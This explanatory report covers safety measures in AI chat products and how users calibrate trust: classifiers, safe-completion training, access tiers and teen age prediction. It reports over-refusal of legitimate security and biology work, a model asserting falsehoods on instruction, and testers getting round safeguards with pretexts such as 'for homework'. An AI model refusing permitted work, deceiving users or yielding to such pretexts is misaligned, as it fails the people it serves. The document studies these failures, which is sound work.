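# Safety Measures in AI Products and Tools for Calibrating Trust in AI

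## Two ways to make an AI product safer to rely on

AI products such as chatbots, search assistants and coding tools give answers that are often useful but sometimes wrong, and some wrong answers can harm the people who act on them. Developers can reduce this harm in two ways. The first is to build in measures, such as training, filters, age checks and permission checks, that stop a harmful answer or action before it has any effect. The second is to help users judge whether to trust a given answer, with confidence labels, links to sources, warnings or lessons in how the system fails. Research on how people decide when to trust a machine predates chatbots, and engineers and psychologists have studied it in pilots and plant operators since the early 1980s.

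### A question about painkillers

Digital Trends' *My friend has cancer. I saw her ask ChatGPT for medical advice* describes a 24-year-old woman in treatment for breast cancer who came home from work dizzy and with gut trouble. She sent ChatGPT a photo of a painkiller and asked whether she could take two pills. Her doctor had told her to take one at a time, and only when the pain was unbearable. She was writing in Hindi, which is not her first language, and mistakenly put "both medicines" instead of "two pills". ChatGPT identified the pill from its ingredients, but its reply also covered a second painkiller that she had discussed in an earlier conversation. It advised her to take one pill, to take two only on a doctor's recommendation, and never to take both medicines together, because that could mean an overdose of diclofenac. Her friend, who wrote the article, still judged the advice accurate.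 The woman said that her pain grew worse a few hours after she took painkillers and that she vomited several times.

If the advice had been wrong, harm could still have been prevented if the product had withheld the dangerous answer, or if the woman had noticed the error and called her doctor. She was poorly placed to do so. She told her friend that ChatGPT "is easier to get answers from" and that she did not know what was real on the internet. The answer's wording would not have helped her much either. Mahmud Omar, a researcher at Mount Sinai quoted in Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support*, says that doctors hesitate or order another test when unsure, while language models give a wrong answer "with the exact same confidence as the right one".

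Two lawsuits describe what may happen when both points fail. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a family is suing OpenAI over a woman's death, alleging that she cut back her epilepsy medicine with ChatGPT's encouragement. *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (CBS News) reports that the plaintiff in an earlier case accuses the company of failing to safeguard people who seek health advice. These are allegations, and neither report establishes what caused the harm.

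How often chatbots give dangerous medical answers depends a good deal on how testers ask. In February 2025 researchers put questions on cancer, vaccines, nutrition and other subjects to five chatbots and judged half the answers problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The researchers wrote the prompts to strain the models (BMJ Future Health, 2026), and developers have since released newer models, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use today. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, when followed without professional guidance. The definition is still useful because it ties the harm to people following an answer without checking it.

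### Models, products and safeguards

A language model is a trained network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. ChatGPT is a product that combines a model with the developer's standing instructions, a memory of earlier chats, filters on requests and answers, and the screen where the user reads the answers. The second painkiller in the Hindi conversation came from the memory feature, so testing the model alone would not have revealed it. Two companies can also build products on the same model and protect their users very differently.

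A safeguard is any measure in a product that prevents, blocks or limits harmful output or action. Some safeguards sit inside the model, as habits that training has instilled, and others sit around it. Any safeguard that sorts cases into harmful and harmless will make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate:

- False positive rate = harmless cases that the check wrongly blocks ÷ all harmless cases.
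- False negative rate = harmful cases that the check lets through ÷ all harmful cases.

A single safeguard can perform badly on both false positives and false negatives. eMarketer's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* describes physicians' tests of ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for medical questions. Its alerts pointing users to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline sometimes appeared in low-risk conversations (a false positive) and sometimes failed to appear when a user described a specific plan for self-harm (a false negative). Making a check stricter normally lowers the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate, so developers need a better check to lower both.

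### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following an AI system's output. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, how capable and dependable it is regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

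Lee and See treated trust as part of a chain of steps taken from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere, so an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Someone in bad pain may distrust a chatbot but follow its advice anyway because the doctor's surgery is closed. The woman with the painkillers said she asked ChatGPT because it was easy, which is a reason to rely on it but not much of a reason to trust it.

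*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke (1994) gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information brought people's confidence closer to the system's real reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice, so a designer who measured only confidence would have thought the information had worked.

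Researchers do not use these words consistently. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) notes that most studies do not explicitly separate trust from reliance. It also mentions a stricter usage, in which people can trust only something they attribute intentions to, because only then can it betray them. A result about "trust" may therefore be based on people's answers to a questionnaire or on what they did, and the two can differ.

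Reliance can go wrong in two directions, depending on whether the AI was right:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance (automation bias makes this more likely) | Appropriate reliance: a justified rejection |

Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over evidence that contradicts it, contributes to overreliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies the idea to AI agents, which take actions as well as write text, in settings where people must decide quickly.

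Both errors have occurred with older machines. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

The table also exposes a cheap way to look successful. Take 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and a user who follows all of them. A warning that makes this user reject one answer in five at random prevents 2 cases of overreliance and creates 18 of underreliance. The user has become more suspicious and no better at discrimination, the ability to tell correct output from incorrect. (Formulas that separate the two belong with the measurement of reliance.)

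### What earlier research on automation found

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, above all taking over when something fails. But skills decay without use. An operator who has spent months watching the controls may be a novice again by the time of an emergency, when the job requires more skill than usual.

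Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good way to check its decisions except to ask whether they look acceptable. A layperson reading a chatbot's answer about diclofenac is in much the same position. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a fluent wrong answer is hard to recognize as a failure.

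In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the terms the field uses for how people handle automation. Use is choosing to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who work with it.

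They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore the base rate, which is how often the thing the alarm is supposed to detect occurs. The base rate also matters for a chatbot's filter. If 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, a filter with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 5% will block 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of the requests it blocks will be harmless. Although those error rates look low, the filter will seem broken to the people it blocks, and some of them will look for a way around it or for another product.

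In Lee and See's 2004 model, how well trust fits a system depends on three properties. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's real capability. Someone who expects nine good answers in ten from a chatbot that gives nine in ten is well calibrated. Resolution is how closely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts a 60% accurate system almost as much as a 95% accurate one has poor resolution. Specificity is trust in the right part of a system at the right time. For example, a person might believe a chatbot's account of what a drug does but doubt its reading of a half-visible label, or grow more careful when an unusual case comes up.

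Calibration gets most of the attention, but it is not enough on its own. Someone who correctly expects nine out of ten answers to be good, but is equally confident in each one, will probably follow all ten. They need specificity to catch the bad one.

People can also lose trust too fast. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. It shows most clearly after a visible error, which people forgive less readily in a machine than in a person, even when the machine errs less often. A user who sees a chatbot get a sum wrong may stop asking it about grammar, where it is strong. The evidence is mixed, however, and in some experiments people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, which psychologists call algorithm appreciation. Wischnewski and colleagues count both attitudes among the likely influences on how far people trust a system.

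### How the two routes may interfere

Bainbridge's argument suggests that a modern safeguard may make users less vigilant by removing most of the errors they could have caught. After a long run of good answers, users may check less and so be more likely to follow a bad one that gets through. For a similar reason, Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

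Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of answers are wrong and users follow half of the wrong ones, so that 5 answers in 100 do harm. A safeguard cuts the wrong answers to 2%. If users stay as alert as before, harm falls to 1 in 100. If they relax and follow 90% of the wrong answers, it falls to 1.8 in 100. The safeguard then loses a fifth of its benefit but is still well worth having. If users ask the same questions as before, the harm rate can rise only if the safeguard removes a smaller share of the errors than users used to catch themselves. But people who find a product reliable may ask it more questions, and more dangerous ones.

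The errors that remain may also be harder to see. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, retells the case of a 60-year-old who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT and ended up hallucinating in hospital. Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four current chatbots. None repeated the bromide mistake. Illingworth thinks the problem now is what the answers leave out, which readers have no way to notice. His informal trial is weak evidence of how common such omissions are, but a person who no longer checks the answers would miss them.

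There are two reasons to doubt this. Bainbridge was writing about operators who had once run the plant by hand, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about painkillers never knew the safe dose. They have no skill to lose, though they may lose a habit of checking. Also, people who are more trusting don't always miss more failures. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) on automation of constant reliability, in which people with high scores for complacency detected 53.4% of its failures and people with low scores detected 18.7%.

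Short experiments will not settle the question, because the supposed decline takes time to develop. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 publications on trust calibration and found no field studies among them. A direct test would have two groups use the same product for weeks, with one group seeing occasional errors and the other almost none, and then show both groups the same wrong answer. Planting errors in a real product to keep users alert is a worse idea. Bainbridge considered the equivalent for control rooms and rejected it because operators would stop trusting the system. She preferred to give them a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator.

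## Training, instructions and filters in chat products

A chat product usually applies several overlapping checks to a request before the user sees an answer, because every check makes mistakes. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, gives it standing instructions, filters the question and the answer, and later reviews past conversations for signs of misuse.

### One request, step by step

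Suppose a technician at a small hospital looks after an old scheduling program whose supplier has closed down. She has only the compiled program, not the source code its programmers wrote. She asks a chatbot to search it for security holes so that she can protect the hospital's network. A criminal who wanted to break into the hospital could send the same request. The steps below combine what OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published about their products. Other products may lack some of these steps or run them in a different order.

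Before the model receives the request, the product looks up the technician's account and sets her permissions based on her login, her plan, her record and an estimate of whether she is an adult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the tests, risks and safeguards of its flagship model, describes a stricter setting for accounts the company considers high-risk. In this setting, Astra refuses most dual-use security requests, which could help either a defender or an attacker. The check fails when a criminal takes over a trusted account, or when the company misjudges a harmless customer.

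Next the product puts the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, before her message and sends both to the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its latest model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in single questions and in longer conversations. A developer can change such instructions without retraining the model. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than its recent predecessors to follow a system prompt that told it to assert something false, if the likely harm was low. Companies that build products on a model write their own system prompts, so their users cannot count on having the safety instructions used on claude.ai.

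A safety classifier, a separate model that labels content as allowed or not allowed, then scores the request. If the score passes a threshold, the developer can respond in several ways. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company may add instructions to the system prompt, for example when someone seems to be producing spam or malware, and in a narrow set of cases may stop the answer. A filter at this point would identify the technician's request as security work but could not determine her motive. Because it runs before the model answers, it also could not determine whether the model would have offered general advice or working attack code.

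The model now writes an answer, a partial answer or a refusal, depending on which responses its training rewarded. It may give dangerous details to someone who tells a plausible story, or refuse the technician because her question resembles an attacker's.

Another filter checks the answer while the model is writing it. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI monitors patterns in the model's internal activity. If these suggest that harmful text is coming, the product pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then blocks the rest or lets it continue. If the filter triggers late, the user has already seen part of a harmful answer. It can also cut off a useful answer by mistake.

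When the filters flag a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer it instead of refusing. This would probably happen to the technician. Anthropic lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for holes in source code but blocks the same work on compiled programs, because attackers more often have to work without the source. Anthropic's revised card for the previous version, Fable 5, describes the same kind of fallback for some work on developing AI models. A weaker answer is better for the technician than none, but if she thinks Fable 5.1 searched her program, she may put too much trust in a reply that it found no holes. The product therefore needs to make clear which model answered.

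Some misuse becomes visible only over many conversations. To find it, Anthropic summarises each interaction and then analyses an account's summaries together. This can reveal, for example, an influence operation whose messages each look harmless on their own. Such monitoring requires access to past conversations, which reduces users' privacy. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

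The last step is account enforcement. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. It can also take away a single tool. Before releasing computer use, which lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in tests that the tool could help people produce spam, so it prepared a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. OpenAI relies on bans partly because it expects that anyone trying to make a biological weapon would need help repeatedly. If so, one dangerous answer matters less than a long series, which a ban can interrupt. But enforcement can't undo harm that has already happened, and a wrongful ban locks a harmless user out of the whole product. Anthropic's post gives no count of warnings, bans or reversals, so outsiders can't tell how often wrongful bans happen.

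These filters look for forbidden subjects and dangerous detail, but they do not check facts. If ChatGPT had wrongly told the woman with the painkillers that two pills were fine, the filters would probably have let the answer through, because medication is a permitted subject.

### From refusals to safe completions

Developers used to train chat models to either help with or refuse each request. This refusal training rewards the model for helping when a request seems innocent and for refusing when it seems malicious. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the model depend too much on wording. They asked o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, for the same technical information about igniting fireworks material in two different ways. It fully answered the neutral version and flatly refused the one that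 sounded more suspicious.

OpenAI's safe-completion training focuses on whether the model's answer is safe, rather than whether the user's request is. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety rules, then records its reasoning and answer. Another model removes the unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains a new model on the remaining examples without showing it the rules, so that it learns to apply them from memory. The examples include full answers, general answers that leave out operational detail, and refusals that give a reason and suggest an alternative.

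After that comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives a score for each one. Helpfulness and safety both run from 0 to 1, and OpenAI multiplies them:

- Reward = helpfulness × safety.

Some invented scores for a dual-use question show the effect:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
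| A general explanation with some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A general explanation with safer alternatives | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If OpenAI averaged the two scores, the dangerous instructions would get 0.5, almost as much as the bare refusal. Multiplying the scores gives them zero and also rewards the model for doing better than a bare refusal.

OpenAI changed its written rules to match. Whether to answer used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A question about how car thieves work may now get a broad overview of well-known methods. Stated intent still counts, so someone who announces a plan to blow up a building should be refused even information that the rules would otherwise allow.

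To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in whether their safety training used safe completions or refusals. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, collected four answers to each, and had another model grade them. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the others. Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 of the requests without seeing OpenAI's rules. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained version's answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%.

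Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from how OpenAI measured it. On malicious requests, the helpfulness score assigned by the grading model rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. But a bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a reply that adds safety education or general guidance scores 2, so longer and kinder refusals could account for much of the rise.

On 620 requests related to biological risk, the two matched versions were about equally safe, and the safe-completion version was more helpful. OpenAI's released models differed far more. Among the answers that graders labelled unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's could do moderate or high harm, against 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was a newer model that differed from o3 in many ways, so this gap cannot be attributed to the new training method alone.

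Over-refusal, the refusal of a request that the model should have answered, also persists. OpenAI reports that Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests in its tests, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Over-refusal on harmless biology requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, which is fair in absolute terms, but the rate doubled. The test requests came partly from attack exercises and synthetic data, so the rates do not describe everyday use.

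A safe completion also leaves things out on purpose, so Illingworth's worry about omissions that readers cannot see applies here too, unless the answer makes clear that something is missing. OpenAI's reward does count a transparent refusal as helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) goes further by keeping the refusal and adding an explanation and constructive alternatives, whereas some other methods replace the refusal with safe content.

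### Why filters run in stages

A second check can clear many of the false alarms that come from the low base rate of harmful requests. A hypothetical product receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its first filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. A slower, better check then runs on everything the first filter flagged.

| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful share of flagged requests |
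|---|---|---|---|
| After the first filter | 950 | about 50,000 | about 2% |
| After the second check | 900 | 5,000 | about 15% |

The second check prevents about 45,000 harmless requests from being blocked but lets 50 more harmful ones through, so the false negative rate rises from 5% to 10%.

Staging also saves money. Suppose the second check costs 50 times as much per request as the first. Running the second check on every request would cost as much as 500 million first checks. Running the first check on every request and the second only on flagged ones would cost as much as about 12.5 million first checks, a fortieth of the amount. Because a flag from the first check only triggers the second, the developer can make the first check very sensitive without annoying users.

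The share of requests that are harmful also limits what a company can fairly do with a flag. Automatic bans based on the first filter would punish users for about 53 harmless requests for every harmful one. Even after the second check, about five in six flags are wrong. A fallback to a weaker model is therefore easier to justify than a ban, which should wait until someone has investigated a pattern.

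Two checks work best when they make different mistakes. If a model's training lets through 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 5%, together they miss 0.5% when their errors are independent, but they can miss as much as 5% when the filter fails on the same requests as the model. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers. OpenAI also runs its ChatGPT filters in stages: a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk.

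### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed figures for one such system, its Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written set of rules for what the filter should allow and block. Anthropic uses a language model to generate examples from the rules and trains the classifier on those examples. The published versions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

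The first version had one filter for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a trial on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with a single classifier that reads each answer together with its question, since an answer may look harmless when read alone. This worked better but used 50% more compute. They then put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it, and finally replaced that first classifier with a linear probe, which needed even less.

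A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies every activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

- p = σ(w · a + b), where a stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

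The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In a worked example from Cunningham and colleagues, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. During training, they average the probe's score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not set off the filter. When the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The two tend to make different mistakes, and together they do better than either alone.

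Testers compared the designs by trying to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In the table, a serious breach is an attack that worked on more than five of the questions.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious breaches per million test queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
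| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The final design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, if the 23.7% reported in 2025 is still a fair estimate of what the earlier system added.

There is little evidence that the final design is the strongest. Testers found one serious breach in about 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or two at the rate of the design above it, so the difference may be due to chance. The evidence of improvement over the earlier system is stronger. The three newer designs together had 8 breaches in about 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system, although the questions and the rewards for testers changed during testing.

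Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own table suggests a much smaller gain. An earlier-style system refused only 0.073% when they measured it on real traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 2025 figure is also a share of conversations, while the new one is a share of single requests. The 0.05% is not a false positive rate either, since some of those refusals were presumably correct. In the hypothetical product with 10 million requests, it would mean 5,000 refusals, at least 4,000 of them wrong.

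The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the second stage, which cleared roughly 99% of them.

A probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks in a set of roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers. Anthropic built Fable 5.1's cyber filters on the same two-stage design and reports that they got the highest possible score on its test for catching harmful examples. High scores on known examples are weaker evidence that filters will stop new attacks. Expert testers outside the main trial found attacks that worked across many questions against the version with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

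### Access tiers

Access tiers give vetted customers looser safeguards than the general public. A filter cannot distinguish a hospital technician from a criminal, but a company can ask the technician to prove who she is.

Anthropic sells one trained model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose filters block risky work in biology and cyber security. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those filters for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. At its release in September 2026, it relaxed them for the life sciences, and Anthropic planned to add security work soon. In tests on cyber tasks, Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like the older Opus 4.8, because the filters fired consistently and Opus 4.8 took over. Any enterprise customer can also use Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, a narrower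 product that scans the customer's code and suggests repairs.

OpenAI announced a pilot for security work in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* describes the two levels of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the product's cyber filters for approved defenders, though the model itself can still refuse. Daybreak Red gives vetted researchers models specially trained for security work.

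OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a program that shows a security hole is real) under normal safeguards and 92% under the Daybreak Blue tier. For attack exercises of the kind companies order against their own systems, the share rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% under Blue, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the tier stays within its purpose.

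In November 2026 OpenAI launched a more specialized model, GPT‑6 Cyber, and announced it in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a post that links to a separate system card. At first only a small number of approved customers could use the model because of fears that it could make attacks much more powerful if misused, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. It completed 95% of the tasks on RemoteExploitBench, while Astra refused all of them even under Daybreak Blue, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The two models also differ in ability, unlike the two versions of Claude. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

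It makes sense to loosen a filter for vetted security workers, as long as the vetting works, because the filter would mostly block harmless requests. Suppose these workers send a million requests and only one is harmful. A filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests would stop about 5,000 of them to catch, at best, one harmful one. The rate of wrongful flags would probably be much higher for security workers, because their ordinary questions resemble attacks. Anyone who steals an approved account also gets the looser safeguards, so OpenAI keeps monitoring vetted users and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

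### The burden on legitimate users

Many people who defend computer systems faced high refusal rates across the leading models in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some security researchers object even to the limits on Daybreak Blue, saying they put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with the guardrails removed, The Vanguard USA reports, citing TechCrunch. Mowshowitz complained that Fable 5 users are sent to Opus 4.8 for a sometimes comically wide range of biology questions.

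Clinicians could run into the same filters. A toxicologist needs to ask how a poison works and what dose is dangerous, but someone planning to poison a person would ask the same questions. OpenAI restricts help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment or modifying a toxin, although some medical researchers have good reasons to do this work. Its access programme for biology is open to eligible life-sciences organizations, so a doctor in a small practice might not qualify.

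A low overall refusal rate can hide this burden. Suppose specialists send one in every 1,000 requests, and a filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of all requests, all of them from specialists. The filter then blocks half of the specialists' requests. Developers would have to publish refusal rates by profession or type of work to show whether this is happening.

The developers accept that their filters block harmless work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that it had deliberately made the filters cautious, that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them, and that it aimed to reduce these errors after launch. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did. It still blocks more than Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic wants a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber skills. OpenAI is addressing the problem by combining more precise safeguards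 with stronger verification. The Daybreak figures suggest that this works for defenders who get access, but it doesn't help other defenders.

Whether a filter hurts defenders more than attackers depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If a free model can do the same work, the filter mostly slows down people who obey the rules. If the restricted model is much better, the filter denies attackers something they cannot easily replace, which could justify many false alarms. Open models keep improving, so a filter that was justified at launch may not be a year later.

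For security work that Fable 5.1 blocks, Anthropic recommends Opus 5 with access through its Cyber Verification Program. The hospital technician could do this, but she would have to apply, and she may not bother for one question about an old piece of software.

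## Protection for minors and people in distress

Chat products tighten safeguards for users who may be under 18 or in a mental health crisis. Because few of these users will say so, the company has to infer it from what they write and how they use the product.

### Estimating a user's age

Children can easily enter a false date of birth, so OpenAI also estimates age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that combines the user's stated age with how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. The company's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. When OpenAI is not confident about a user's age, it applies the safer settings.

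If the model estimates that a user is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, a version it announced in August 2026. This version reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting, and it has no ads. The estimate can change, so an adult may be moved after using the ordinary version for some time. OpenAI then emails the user and offers an age check through an outside company, Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both.

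If the model mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult loses access to some content and has to show their face or an ID to get it back. A teenager mistaken for an adult goes without the extra protection but usually has no reason to complain, so OpenAI will probably hear much more about the first error than the second.

Suppose 100,000 of a million accounts belong to teenagers, and the model correctly identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of the adults for teenagers. It would move 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults to the teen version and miss 10,000 teenagers. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page gives the real error rates.

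### Parental controls and limits on teenagers

Parents can link their own ChatGPT account to a teenager's. They can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as memory, but they can't read the conversations, and the teenager can break the link, as Nield explains in *I Analyzed the Seven Biggest AI Chatbots*. OpenAI also promises to alert linked parents when it detects signs of acute distress. The only control specific to Google's Gemini is a switch that turns it on or off.

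Two organizations tested these alerts in 2026 and got poor results. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the non-profit Common Sense Media sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as advertised. But testers who explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts received no alerts. The ratio in the title of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) may make the system look worse than it is, since one alert could cover a whole crisis. For accounts that showed a crisis, the share whose parents were alerted would be more informative.

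OpenAI disputes the finding. In a statement quoted in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), it argues that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, in which case the test could not establish whether alerts work. Even if that is right, a parent who has linked the accounts and thinks the alerts are on is unprotected during the delay.

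The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran the other test. It opened four accounts with a 13-year-old's date of birth, in Ireland, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and linked each to a parent account. According to Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un “adolescente”*, the group judged as harmful 41% of answers about self-harm, eating disorders and drug abuse. The share rose to 82% when testers tried simple ways around the safeguards, such as claiming a request was for homework. Parents did not reliably receive alerts. OpenAI responded that the method does not reflect typical use, and the 41% figure certainly does not measure how often teenagers' ordinary chats go wrong. CCDH also counted an answer as harmful if it gave dangerous information alongside a warning or a helpline number, which seems fair because the reader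 still gets the information.

A parent who relies on an alert that doesn't arrive may be worse off than one who never expected it, because relying on the alert gives the parent less reason to ask how the child is doing. Oregon made a related complaint in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

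Character.AI, a service where people talk to role-playing characters, went further and stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots (dpa-AFX, *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy*, 2026). This removes the need to judge each of a teenager's messages, but it makes the age estimate matter more, because an error can lock an adult out of the main product or give a teenager full access to it.

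### The privacy objection

To identify teenagers, a company must also analyse the behaviour of adults, and adults wrongly classed as minors must submit a selfie or an official document to correct the mistake. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* criticises OpenAI for presenting the selfie check as fast and simple without clearly calling it biometric.

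OpenAI responds that Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Users can also keep the teen version without verifying anything, unless a separate notice in their account requires it. This addresses the worry about selfies better than the worry about behaviour, because someone who doesn't want OpenAI to estimate their age can avoid it only by verifying with Persona, and not every account has that option.

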